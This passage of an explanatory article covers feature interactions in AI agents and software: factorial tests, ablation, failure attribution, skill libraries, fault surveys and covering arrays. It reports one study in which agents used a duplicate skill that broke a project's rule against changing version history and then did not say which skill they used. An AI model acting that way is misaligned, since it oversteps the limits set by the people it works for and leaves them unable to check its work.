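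Switching off the memory also shortens the language model's input, which could change the replies regardless of what the missing entries contained. Replacing the entries with the same amount of harmless text would separate the two effects. Whether the developers need this control depends on their question, as Zhang (2026) argues in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate the tools and skills of AI agents. A plain on/off comparison is right for deciding whether to ship the memory, since the longer input would ship with it. To find out whether the sad entries cause the gloom, the developers need the replacement text. Zhang cites a study of web agents by Hajimiri and colleagues, in which the gains from an add-on could disappear once the plain agent was allowed 15 steps instead of 10.

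### Testing all four combinations

A factorial experiment tests every combination of settings for two or more switches. The example below is invented, as is the assistant. The developers write 800 scripted conversations in which a simulated user mentions an old sorrow early on and later makes neutral remarks about the weather or the trains. They randomly assign 200 conversations to each of four versions of the assistant. In versions with the memory on, the memory starts with the same nine days of entries. A conversation counts as gloomy if the assistant answers a neutral remark by bringing up a past sorrow.

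| | Mood tracker off | Mood tracker on |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 2% (4 of 200) | 4% (8 of 200) |
| Memory on | 5% (10 of 200) | 31% (62 of 200) |

On its own, the memory raises the rate of gloomy sessions by 3 points and the tracker raises it by 2. If the effects simply added up, the assistant with both would be gloomy in 2 + 3 + 2 = 7% of sessions. The actual rate is 24 points higher. This difference is the interaction contrast:

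31 − 5 − 4 + 2 = 24 points

The memory adds 3 points when the tracker is off and 27 when it is on, a difference of 24 points.

The standard error, which measures how much the contrast would vary from one such experiment to the next, comes from the four rates:

√[(0.02×0.98 + 0.05×0.95 + 0.04×0.96 + 0.31×0.69) / 200] ≈ 0.04, or 4 points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 16 to 32 points, so chance is a very poor explanation of the result. The calculation assumes 800 independent conversations. If the developers had written only 20 scripts and run each one many times, the true uncertainty would probably be larger.

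Measuring an interaction takes more data than measuring a single effect. Here, the memory's effect averaged over both tracker settings has a standard error of 2 points, but the interaction contrast has a standard error of 4, so measuring it equally well would take four times as many sessions. An interaction of 5 points would probably have gone unnoticed. Each extra switch also doubles the number of versions, reaching 1,024 with ten switches, which is why testers of larger systems use covering arrays.

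### What one-at-a-time ablation would report

Suppose the developers had started from the finished assistant and removed one component at a time. Removing the memory would have cut the rate from 31% to 4%, a drop of 27 points, and removing the tracker would have cut it to 5%, a drop of 26. Each component would seem to cause nearly all the gloom. The two drops add up to 53 points, but the components together raise the rate by only 29. The sum is 24 points too high because each drop includes the full 24-point interaction.

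Adding one component at a time to the bare language model gives the opposite impression. The memory lowers the score by 3 points and the tracker by 2, and a release manager might reasonably accept both drops.

Ablation can also miss a cause. Suppose the assistant had a running summary of past conversations as well as the memory, and that 2% of sessions were gloomy with neither component, 30% with either one alone, and 31% with both. Removing either one from the full system would lower the rate by only one point, so the developers would conclude that neither was a cause. The interaction contrast is 31 − 30 − 30 + 2 = −27 points, and a large negative value like this suggests that the two components do the same harm.

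One way to avoid the double counting is to use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a component's effect over every possible order of adding the components. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a tool that uses it to divide responsibility among the events in an agent's run. In the companion, the memory would get (3 + 27) / 2 = 15 points and the tracker (2 + 26) / 2 = 14. These add up to the correct 29, but they don't show that each component is nearly harmless alone, so it is better to publish all four rates.

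### Points or odds

The contrast above is a difference in percentage points. Many statisticians would analyse the table using odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A rate of 31% gives odds of 0.31 / 0.69 = 0.45. The memory alone multiplies the odds of a gloomy session by 2.58, and the tracker alone by 2.04. If the effects multiplied, the two together would raise the odds by a factor of 5.27, giving a rate of 9.7%. The observed odds are about 4.2 times the predicted odds.

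Both scales show a positive interaction, but the evidence is much stronger on the points scale, where the contrast is six standard errors from zero. On the odds scale, the 95% interval for the factor of 4.2 runs from about 1.03 to 17, so it barely excludes 1, the value for no interaction. The odds calculation depends heavily on the cell with neither component, which had only four gloomy sessions. One or two more such sessions would have changed the result noticeably.

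The direction of an interaction can even depend on the scale, so a team could pick whichever description it preferred. Suppose the rate is 10% with neither component, 30% with either one alone, and 55% with both. In percentage points, the contrast is 55 − 30 − 30 + 10 = +5, so the components seem to make each other worse. In odds, the joint effect is only 0.74 times what the separate effects predict, so they seem to dampen each other.

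Developers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results. Percentage points suit a decision about release because they measure how many sessions are affected, in this case 24 more in every hundred than the separate effects would produce. Odds work better when the rates are already high, since adding percentage points can predict a rate above 100%. The choice matters less when an effect changes sign, because both scales would show an interaction if the memory reduced gloom without the tracker but increased it with the tracker.

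### What the contrast leaves open

The developers assigned the conversations at random and changed only the two switches, so the result establishes that the memory's effect on the replies depends on whether the tracker is running. This dependence makes it a feature interaction. A positive contrast, like synergy, does not show that the gloom is emergent in any of the stricter senses.

The mechanism is still unknown. The memory might return sad entries as soon as one message gets a low score, or the assistant's own sad replies might lower the score over several exchanges. A fifth version, with both components on but the tracker reading only the user's messages, could help to tell these apart. If the rate fell from 31% to about 5%, the loop through the assistant's replies would be essential. If it stayed near 31%, a single low score would be enough. The developers could also give the memory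 mood scores from other conversations, to check whether the actual score matters or any changing score causes the problem.

The experiment's results are also limited to the conditions tested. Another language model might ignore sad entries. A real user who is upset by a reply may write sadder messages, whereas a script sends the same messages whatever the reply. Sessions this short cannot show a drift that takes weeks, so simulation is better suited to studying it.

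### Replacing an output with a better one

Some components cannot be removed. An image captioner without its language model produces no captions, so developers would learn very little from an ablation. They can instead replace the component's output with a corrected one and see whether the final result improves.

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, did this with the captioner that described a blender on top of a cake. They paid crowdworkers to stand in for better components on 1,000 images. Some workers corrected the detector's list of objects and activities. Others, who could not see the image, removed captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and a third group chose the best of the ranking component's top ten. After each correction, the rest of the system ran as usual, and more workers rated the final captions. All the corrections and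 ratings cost $1,850, presumably far less than building three better components.

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranking component | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the ranking component helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to be the best place to start. Correcting only the language model helped little, because most captions with language mistakes also had other faults. Every component contributed to the failures, and correcting any one of them helped far less than correcting all three.

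The average gains in the table are nearly additive, although Nushi and colleagues describe the components as entangled. Correcting the components separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, a total of 27.5, and correcting all three together gained 29.1. The interaction is larger on the odds scale, where the separate effects predict 82% satisfactory captions and the observed odds are 1.4 times the predicted odds. The table covers only five of the eight possible combinations and omits the three pairs, so one cannot tell which components account for the joint effect or whether two interactions cancelled out.

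The entanglement is easier to see in single images. In one, a teddy bear wearing glasses sits on a keyboard. The detector wrongly reported a computer, and the original caption put the teddy bear on top of it. When workers removed the computer from the list, the caption got worse. It described a person wearing the glasses and holding the bear, although there was no person in the picture. The language model had assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it added a more plausible wearer.

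Correcting only the detector's activity words lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. The fall could easily be noise, but the language model did fail to make sense of some corrected words, producing captions such as "A woman holding an office". In the tax program, by contrast, correcting one module can expose an existing bug elsewhere but should never make a correct return wrong. Kästner and colleagues suggest that a learned component may come to compensate for the usual mistakes in its input, so that a corrected input takes it outside the conditions it was trained for.

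The companion's developers could use the same method by asking a person to score the user's mood and sending that score to the memory. If the gloom disappeared, a better tracker might be worth building. Nushi and colleagues designed their procedure for systems without loops, though. In the companion, each reply affects the next message, so the person would have to supply a new score at every turn. Human corrections also show roughly the most a repair could achieve, since even an improved tracker would make mistakes.

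### Finding the step that went wrong

Finding which component caused a failure has become harder since 2016. In a multi-agent system, language-model agents with different jobs, such as planning, searching and checking, pass messages to one another over dozens of steps. When the final answer is wrong, somebody has to read the whole exchange to find out why. Researchers call this task failure attribution and have tried to automate it with language models.

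In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failures from 127 such systems in a benchmark called Who&When and had people label the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best automated method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Newer models do better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five recent commercial models on the benchmark's records. GPT-5.6 Terra found the labelled step in 52% of the short records, which average nine steps, and Opus 4.8 found it in 39% of the long ones, which average 29. The percentages correspond to only 28 long records, so one record changes the 39% figure by 3.6 points.

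Zheng and colleagues also found that the internal activity of small open models contains more information about the answer than their output does. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of Qwen 7B picked out the right step in 48% of the short records, compared with 14% for the same model with the best prompt.

Part of the difficulty is missing information. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, point out that the Who&When records contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. They collected 220 failures with complete inputs. Their main method, an agent that searches the record for evidence, identified the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, it identified the right step in only about 17%. Letting it rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy from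 30.3% to 33.3%, a gain of about seven cases. The companion's developers should therefore log what the memory passes to the language model, because a log without it leaves out the most useful evidence.

The bigger problem is that a single right answer may not exist. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they considered faulty in 289 records. All three marked only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked, and 56.1% were marked by just one. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web before writing code, while another might find starting with code acceptable. The researchers also ran language models several times to rank suspicious steps, and the rankings matched the experts' votes much better than chance. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse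 than they are by accepting only one step as the cause of a failure. That seems at least partly right, but the experts were also working from transcripts, so a model that agrees with them hasn't necessarily found the cause.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) makes this objection in general terms. Someone who only reads a finished record cannot distinguish the cause of a failure from something that merely accompanied it. For example, verification failures, a category in a widely used classification of agent failures, are also frequent in successful runs. Identifying the cause requires changing the suspected step, running the system again from there, and checking whether the result changes. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores diagnoses this way, giving credit when changing the chosen step improves the outcome, whether or not anyone labelled that step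 as the cause. However, changing a step can improve the outcome even if the failure began elsewhere.

Even a rerun does not always identify a single faulty component. Who&When defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. In the companion, correcting either the mood score or the memory's choice of entries would probably have prevented most of the gloomy replies. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several steps can pass this test. The convention is to take the first, which would blame the tracker simply because it runs before the memory. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later component if it was supposed to catch the error and missed it. Under their rule, adding a checker to the companion could move the blame without changing anything the tracker does.

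When no single correction is enough, *DCFA* (2026) picks the one that helps most. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) takes the better approach of reporting sets of repairs. For the companion, the report would read "correct the score or correct the retrieval". For the imaginary assistant with both a memory and a running summary, it would read "correct the memory and the summary". A ranked list of suspects would not show whether the developers have to make one correction or both.

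### Adding skills to a library

Agent skills are packages of instructions that are unusually convenient for experiments on combinations, because researchers can install or remove one without changing anything else. The agent usually sees only each skill's name and a short description until it chooses one, and then it reads the full instructions.

Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, measured how agents' performance changes as their skill library grows. They chose tasks for which a particular skill, or small set of skills, had raised the success rate by at least 4 points. They compared agents that had only those skills with agents that had 52, 102 or 202 skills. With 202 skills, the rate of completing the whole task fell by 21 points, averaged over two models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. In a task that involved counting coins in a video game, the agents kept opening a skill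 for extracting video frames, whose description seemed to fit the request better than those of the skills that helped.

Song and Wei split the fall into two parts: "skill shadowing", in which the agent chooses a wrong skill or none, and the harm from a longer list even when the agent chooses correctly. At 202 skills, they estimate 14 points for shadowing and 7 for the longer list, though the second estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They conclude that shadowing is the main problem.

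That conclusion rests mostly on Haiku. With the full library, the share of Haiku's runs that used no skill rose from 19% to 66%, so its usual failure was to use none. Sonnet nearly always used a skill, though increasingly a wrong one, and its estimates point the other way, with 4 points for shadowing and 11 for the longer list, both very uncertain. The split also compares runs grouped by the agent's choice of skill, and Zhang's review warns against reading such comparisons as causal. The tasks on which Haiku still finds the right skill among 202 may be the easier ones. The total fall of 21 points does not have this weakness, because the experimenters decided which library each run received.

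Choosing the tasks by their results may also bias the comparison. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026), which reanalyses the benchmark that Song and Wei used, explains how. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time with or without a skill, it will succeed in all of three trials without the skill 34% of the time. A rule that skips the skill in those cases and keeps the trials as its score will appear to gain about 10 points from luck alone. Similar luck could make a helpful skill look more helpful than it is. If Song and Wei reused their selection runs as the baseline, part of the fall was scores returning to their usual level. This effect is unlikely to explain why the drop grows steadily from 8 to 14 to 21 points as the library grows.

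Agents also did worse with larger libraries in other experiments, though the decline began at different sizes. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports a study in which an agent chose the right skill 96–98% of the time from libraries of 16 to 32 skills, but only 64% from a library of 256. In *Skill-Use* (2026), the main drop came between one skill and ten, and in most failures the agent used no skill. Names also seem to matter. *Skill++* (2026) describes a small experiment with 81 newly added skills whose names collided with existing ones. When they were given clearer names, the agent had every skill it needed for 11 more requests. Adding a meaningless suffix instead lowered the number by one, so the improvement came from the clearer meaning and not just from making the names different.

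### Two skills for the same job

All these studies count failed tasks or badly chosen skills. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Skill Too Many*, looked for damage that a task score would miss. In one of their examples, a project has a skill called "checkpoint" that saves notes about unfinished work and forbids the agent to change the project's version history. Somebody installs a second skill for the same job. The agent uses the second one, saves the notes and commits the work to the history. This completes the task but breaks the project's rule, and the agent doesn't say in its reply which skill it used.

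To find realistic pairs, they reconstructed which skills the coding agent Claude Code would load in 20,947 public software repositories:

1. For each installed skill, a program found the ten others with the most similar names and descriptions, both within the same project and among skills by other authors. This produced 822,109 candidate pairs.
2. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, read a stratified sample of 3,754 pairs and confirmed that 1,639 of them did the same job. Two people checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with it moderately well.
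3. From the confirmed pairs, the researchers selected 312 that could run without an internet service and had requirements they could check.

They estimate that nearly one in four installed skills already shares a project with another skill for the same job.

Before any runs, GPT-6 Astra also listed each skill's "core functions", meaning specific, checkable requirements that a capable model would not usually meet unprompted. "Fidelity" is the share of the first three relevant core functions that a run fulfils. Each pair then ran in four main configurations on the models Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5. In the table, A is the installed skill, B the similar one and C an unrelated one.

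| Installed | Runs that use A | Fidelity to A |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 70% | 57% |
| B only | A is absent | 46% |
| A and B | 50% | 55% |
| A and C | 64% | 57% |

Adding the similar skill lowered the use of A by 19.9 points. Task completion rose by 1.9 points, which is within the range of chance. Fidelity fell by 2.6 points, and the drop was concentrated in the core functions that B does not share, where fidelity fell by 5.6 points. A benchmark that measured only task completion would not have detected these declines.

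The unrelated skill, C, is the control that most library studies lack. It lowered the use of A by 5.9 points, although the agents used C in only 3% of runs, so even a rarely used entry in the list has some effect. The similar skill lowered the use of A by a further 14 points, and only this further drop can be attributed to similarity.

Nobody ran the tasks with neither skill, so these four configurations are not a factorial experiment. The missing run matters for fidelity but not for the use of A, which must be zero when A is not installed. With only B installed, the agents still fulfilled 46% of A's core functions, although B asks for only about a quarter of them, so they apparently met many of the requirements without any instruction. A run with neither skill would have shown how many, and therefore how much each skill contributes. The engineers' definition of feature interaction requires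 only a comparison between A alone and A with B, and by that definition the evidence for an interaction is strong.

Yan and colleagues distinguish two ways B could do harm. In substitution, the agent uses B instead of A. In interference, it uses A but the result changes anyway. Interference was the smaller problem, since runs that used A account for only 20% of the lost fidelity. Runs that used only B account for 36%, and runs that used neither account for 45%. The last group is hard to interpret because agents often ignored A even when it was the only one of these skills installed. Substitution was also nearly invisible to the user, as the agent's final reply named the skill it had used in only one of the 113 runs where B replaced A.

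The effect does not seem limited to one product. On 193 of the pairs, OpenAI's Codex agent, running three other models, used A 18.2 points less often when B was present, compared with 20.1 points less often for Claude Code on the same pairs. In 89% of comparisons, repeating a run gave the same result for whether the agent used A. Claude Code normally limits the length of the skill list, and under that limit nearly all the lists shown to Opus 5 would have lost at least one of the two descriptions. The researchers raised the limit so that the models could see both, so the rates under the normal limit may be different.

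To find out when the agent commits itself, Yan and colleagues looked at pairs where the same model opened A first in one run and B first in another. Fidelity on the core functions that only A has was 9.4 points lower when the agent opened B first. In 97% of those B-first runs, the agent had not yet changed any file. This is suggestive, but the agents chose which skill to open, so something else in those runs might have influenced both the choice and the result.

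So the researchers added a guard, a small program that blocks the agent's first attempt to read B and tells it to use A. They took the 187 combinations of pair and model in which the agent had previously opened B first, and ran each with and without the guard, in random order. After a blocked attempt, the agent switched to A in 96% of cases. Fidelity on the core functions exclusive to A rose by 9.1 points over all runs, and task completion did not change significantly.

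This is much better evidence that the first read matters, because the experimenters controlled it. But the guard both blocks B and recommends A, and a version that only recommended A might have worked nearly as well. The guard also requires a person to decide, for each pair of skills, which one the user would prefer.

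## Surveys of faults and the tests built on them

Few teams can test all 1,024 versions of a system with ten on/off switches. Testing far fewer would be enough if failures usually required only two or three particular settings at once. Researchers have tried to find out whether they do by counting the conditions behind each failure in old fault reports.

### Conditions per fault

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large data system that NASA was developing. They compared the results with earlier counts for medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. For each failure, they counted the conditions that had to hold at the same time for it to occur. If a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two.

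*Combinatorial Testing* (Bryce, Lei and colleagues, 2010) lists the results alongside later ones for network security software. The table gives the percentage of faults that needed no more than the stated number of conditions to occur.

| System | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
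| Browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

No fault needed more than six conditions, and most needed one or two. A fault with one condition involves no interaction, so about two thirds of the faults in the medical devices and the NASA database were ordinary bugs, compared with 17% in the network security software.

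The medical devices' faults were among the easiest to trigger, even though the devices were finished products. Kuhn and colleagues had expected faults in such products to be harder to trigger, because testing and use should already have exposed the easy ones.

These are counts of conditions, which may be input values as well as components. Kuhn and colleagues count only one condition for the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4 had reached. Someone counting components could call the same failure an interaction between old software and a new rocket.

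### Configuration bugs in Linux

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has more than ten thousand optional features that people choose from when they build it. Abal, Brabrand and Wąsowski (2014), in *42 Variability Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, looked for bugs that occur only with some choices of features. They searched more than 400,000 records of code changes for words that suggested both a bug and a feature setting, then read the likely ones by hand. They stopped at 42 bugs, after several months.

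Thirty of the 42 Linux kernel bugs were feature interactions. Twelve involved three or more features, and the most complex involved five. The compiler can detect 17 of the bugs, but these still got into the official code, presumably because the developers who introduced them had compiled only configurations that didn't trigger them. Most of the bugs involved a feature from a different part of the kernel than the one where the error appeared, and most Linux developers work on only one part.

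In one case, a driver for a Texas Instruments chip uses a pointer, a variable that holds a memory address, but the line that gives the pointer a valid address belongs to a different feature. If someone builds a kernel with the driver but without that feature, the driver follows an empty pointer and the kernel crashes. Of the 42 bugs, 22 likewise appear only when at least one feature is switched off.

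A common shortcut in testing is to switch on as many features as possible and test only that configuration. Abal and colleagues calculate that this would find 20 of the 42 bugs, while switching off one feature at a time, with all the others on, would find 40. They recommend the second method, which would mean testing thousands of configurations for Linux.

The figure of 40 out of 42 is optimistic, since Abal and colleagues designed the method after seeing the same 42 bugs. In *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems*, Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues (2016) tried it on 135 known faults in 24 programs, including 30 from Abal and colleagues' collection. It found about four fifths of them, as did a method that needs far less testing because it checks only two configurations of each file, one with everything on and one with everything off.

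The larger collection otherwise resembles the earlier surveys. Of its faults, 56% needed only one option to trigger them, 84% needed two or fewer, and 93% needed three or fewer. One fault needed seven options to be off. A tutorial from SBA Research (2019) still states that nobody has seen a failure involving more than six variables.

*Variability Bugs in Highly-Configurable Systems* (Abal, Melo and colleagues, 2017) extended the Linux study to Apache, the BusyBox utilities and the firmware of a 3D printer. Three new researchers repeated the procedure, and all the original observations held for the combined set of 98 bugs. The findings are therefore less likely to be peculiar to Linux, but any bias in the procedure would affect all four systems.

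### Order and visibility

Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild*, propose sorting feature interactions by order and visibility. The order is the number of features involved minus one, so an interaction between two features has order one. (Testers call the same thing a two-way interaction, which is the usage from here on.)

Visibility concerns where the interaction appears. An external interaction changes what the system does for its users. For example, one mail server encrypts a message and sends it to a second, whose forwarding feature passes it on to a third. If the second server doesn't have the third's key, it forwards the message in plain text. External interactions can also affect speed or memory use. An internal interaction appears only in the code, for instance as a block that the compiler includes only when two features are both on,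 or in how one feature passes control to another.

Apel and colleagues counted a different kind of interaction in each of four programs. In Linux, they looked at blocks of code that depend on several settings and found some that depend on 34. They looked at reported faults in the GCC compiler and effects on speed in Apache, and found that interactions among many features were rare in both. These results show that the number of parts that have to combine depends heavily on what one counts as an interaction. They are preliminary and come from different programs, so they don't establish that internal interactions always involve more features.

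For example, the companion assistant's gloom needs two components, the mood tracker and the memory, as well as an old sorrow in the memory and a message that gets a low score. Abal and colleagues, who counted only settings, would call this a two-way fault, while Kuhn and colleagues would count all four conditions.

### Faults that never reach a survey

A fault enters one of these surveys only if somebody noticed it, reported it and worked out its cause. Complicated faults are presumably more likely to drop out at each stage.

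Of the 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, only 109 had reports with enough information to count how many conditions the fault needed. In 106 of those, it needed one or two. The share for all 342 could be anywhere from 31%, if every one of the other 233 faults needed more than two conditions, to 99%, if none did. Neither extreme is likely, but the 97% in the table covers only the 109 faults that could be counted.

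Some of the counts of five or six may instead be too high. Browser and server reports did not always make clear whether a condition was necessary, and when they didn't, the researchers assumed it was.

Abal and colleagues left out bugs whose failures they could not reconstruct, and they say their numbers should not be used to estimate how common each kind of bug is in Linux. Apel and colleagues say mature programs are a biased sample because their developers have already removed many interactions.

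The reporting problem would probably be worse for a companion assistant. A kernel crash leaves an error message, but a user who finds the assistant depressing may stop using it without reporting why.

### Covering arrays

If every fault in a system needs at most *t* conditions to trigger it, testing every combination of *t* settings will expose them all. Kuhn and colleagues add that this holds only if each variable has a small set of distinct values and the behaviour does not depend on complicated sequences of events. Nobody knows *t* in advance. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the pattern in the fault surveys the "interaction rule" and recommends covering combinations of four to six settings, though it acknowledges that this cannot guarantee finding every defect.

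One test can cover many combinations at once, which keeps the number of tests low. Take three switches in the companion: the mood tracker, the memory, and the scheduler that sends unprompted messages. There are eight configurations, but these four contain every pair of settings:

| Test | Tracker | Memory | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
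| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations: both off, both on, and each on without the other. This makes the table a covering array of strength two, also called a pairwise array. It would expose any fault that depends on two of the switches, but would miss a fault that occurs only when all three are on, because no test has that combination.

With ten switches there are 45 pairs of switches and four combinations for each pair, which makes 180 pairs of settings. Six tests can cover them all. Call the switches A to J:

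| Test | Switches that are on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

The construction is simple. Every switch is off in test 1 and on in exactly three of the other five tests. There are ten ways to choose three tests from five, and each switch gets a different one. The array then covers every pair for three reasons:

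1. Test 1 has both switches off.
2. Two choices of three tests out of five must overlap, so both switches are on together at least once.
3. The two choices differ, so each switch is on at least once while the other is off.

Covering larger combinations takes more tests. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* shows an array of 13 tests that covers every three-way combination of ten switches. The number of tests rises faster when each input has many values. For 20 inputs with ten values each, Kuhn and colleagues cite a tool that covers all pairs with 180 tests, but estimate that covering all four-way combinations would take about 20,000.

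Constraints make arrays harder to build. Some features require or exclude others, and the version of Linux that Medeiros and colleagues studied had 293,826 such rules. They could not generate a three-way array for it with 120 gigabytes of memory. The developer of another tool estimated that the job could take months. Even the pairwise array missed some valid pairs, because the program that built it relied on shortcuts.

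### Comparing the tests with known answers

Measuring how many faults a covering array misses requires a system whose faults are all known. *Test them all, is it worth it?* (Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues, 2017) came close to providing one by testing all 26,256 configurations of JHipster, a program that generates web applications from the user's choice of database, login method and other options. The tests ran on 80 machines for four nights, after eight person-months of preparation.

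Of the configurations, 35.7% failed to compile or build. Six interactions explained nearly all the failures, five of them between two options and one among four. No fault came from a single option, perhaps because the developers had already found such faults.

| Sample | Configurations | Faults found (of 6) | Average for random samples of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' usual tests | 12 | 0 | 2.7 |
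| Pairwise | 41 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Three-way | 126 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Four-way | 374 | 6 | 5.6 |

The developers ran 12 representative configurations at every change to the code, but choosing 12 at random would have worked better.

The pairwise array did only slightly better than a random sample, because most of the faults were easy to trigger. Combining the MariaDB database with the Gradle build tool, for example, broke 13% of all configurations. A covering array has a clearer advantage with rare combinations. The MongoDB database and social login together affected only 0.5% of configurations, so a random sample of 41 would include that pair about 18% of the time, while a proper pairwise array always includes it. The three-way array found the four-way fault only because one of its configurations happened to contain all four settings.

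Researchers can also insert faults deliberately. In *Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing for Software*, Kuhn and Okun used a module of an aircraft collision-avoidance system with 12 inputs and 38 usable faulty versions. Pairwise tests exposed 53% of the faults, three-way tests 74%, four-way tests 89% and five-way tests all of them. The five-way tests used 4,220 of the 230,400 possible sets of inputs.

*An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reported worse results for train control software. Pairwise tests found an average of 52% of the inserted faults, three-way tests 57% and four-way tests 60%. These gains were small, so the remaining faults probably depended on something the tests did not vary. The study suggests the timing of inputs and the state of the system. Inserted faults may be harder to trigger than natural ones, but the result is still a reason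 for caution when testing systems with memory.

### When the order matters

An ordinary covering array specifies which settings to combine, but not the order of events. The same two features can fail in one order and work in another, as happened with telephone call screening and forwarding. A sequence covering array is a set of tests in which every choice of *t* events occurs in every possible order, with other events allowed in between.

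Covering every pair of events in both orders takes only two tests, however many events there are: one runs through the list forwards and the other backwards. Three-event orders take more work. Suppose the companion's developers want to vary the order of four events:

- **S:** the user mentions a sorrow.
- **M:** the memory stores its summaries.
- **R:** the assistant restarts.
- **N:** the user makes a neutral remark.

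There are 24 possible orders, but these six contain every three events in all six of their orders:

| Test | Order of events |
|---|---|
| 1 | N, S, M, R |
| 2 | S, N, R, M |
| 3 | M, S, R, N |
| 4 | M, N, R, S |
| 5 | R, S, M, N |
| 6 | R, N, M, S |

The gloom appears only if the assistant hears of a sorrow, stores it and then receives a neutral remark. Only test 5 has S, M and N in that order. A tester who always began with the neutral remark, to check that the assistant was working, would never see the fault.

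However, each event occurs only once in these tests. If the assistant becomes gloomy only after twenty rounds of slightly sad replies, none of the six orders will reveal it.

### Tool servers

An AI agent often gets its tools from other companies through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting a language model to outside software. Each MCP server offers one or more tools, such as a web search or a calendar. Easterbrook and Payne's *Tool-space Interference* describes how users who combine these tools can cause tool-space interference, in which adding a reasonable tool or agent makes the whole system worse at its tasks. This is a form of feature interaction, although the engineers' definition of feature interaction would also include harmless changes.

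Payne and other researchers at Microsoft examined 1,470 servers from public registries in 2025. They wrote a program that counts each server's tools, measures their descriptions and tries them out. It found several likely causes of trouble:

- **Names.** Two tools with the same name cause the language model's provider to reject the request. Tools called "search", "web_search" and "google_search" can coexist, but an agent may confuse them.
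- **Numbers.** OpenAI's interface accepted at most 128 tools, and its documentation recommended well under 20. Many single servers offered more than 20.
- **Length.** Some tools returned more than 128,000 tokens in one response, which was more than GPT-4o could take in.
- **Instructions.** OpenAI recommended including examples of tool use for some of its models and discouraged them for others. A server usually has no information about which model will read its descriptions.

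The limits on the number of tools and the length of responses date from 2025 and depend on the model, but using a larger model does not solve the problem of tool names. The researchers advise server developers to offer few tools, keep responses short, choose distinctive names and report which models they have tested.

The program examined each server separately, so the survey counts features that could cause interference, not how often interference happens. The experiments with agent skills are better evidence of that frequency, because Yan and colleagues compared the same agent with and without a second skill.

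In the older solution, one team built the whole agent. Payne's example is Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrating agent assigns work to other agents that write code or browse the web. If the orchestrator picks the wrong agent, the developers can change any part of the system. But when users add servers themselves, often nobody has tested that combination.

A covering array cannot easily fill this gap. The 1,470 servers form 1,079,715 pairs. By the same construction as for ten switches, 14 tests would cover them all, but each test would need nearly 800 servers installed at once. No agent could use that many tools properly, so every test would fail for the same uninformative reason. A test with ten servers covers only 45 pairs, so covering them all would take at least 24,000 tests. A marketplace could reduce the number by testing only servers with similar descriptions together,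 as telephone engineers did when they filtered pairs of features.

### Surveys of failures among agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025), the best-known survey of failures in multi-agent systems, sorts them into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Misalignment includes cases where one agent withholds information that another needs or ignores what another has said.

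This is useful for deciding what to look for, but the types describe only what went wrong in a run. A tester also needs to know the size of the smallest set of components and settings that would make it go wrong again. For example, a failure to check a result might involve only the checking agent, or it might occur only when a particular planner sends that agent unusually long reports. These cases belong to the same type but would need different tests.

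Later collections such as Who&When label the agent and step responsible for each failure, but they still don't give the number of conditions involved. A study by In and colleagues found that experts often disagree about such labels.

A survey comparable to the one by Kuhn and colleagues would have to reproduce each failure and remove conditions one at a time until the failure stopped. This is expensive when each attempt runs several language models, but without such a survey there is little basis for assuming that two-way or even six-way tests are enough for AI systems.

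### Testing the companion with an array

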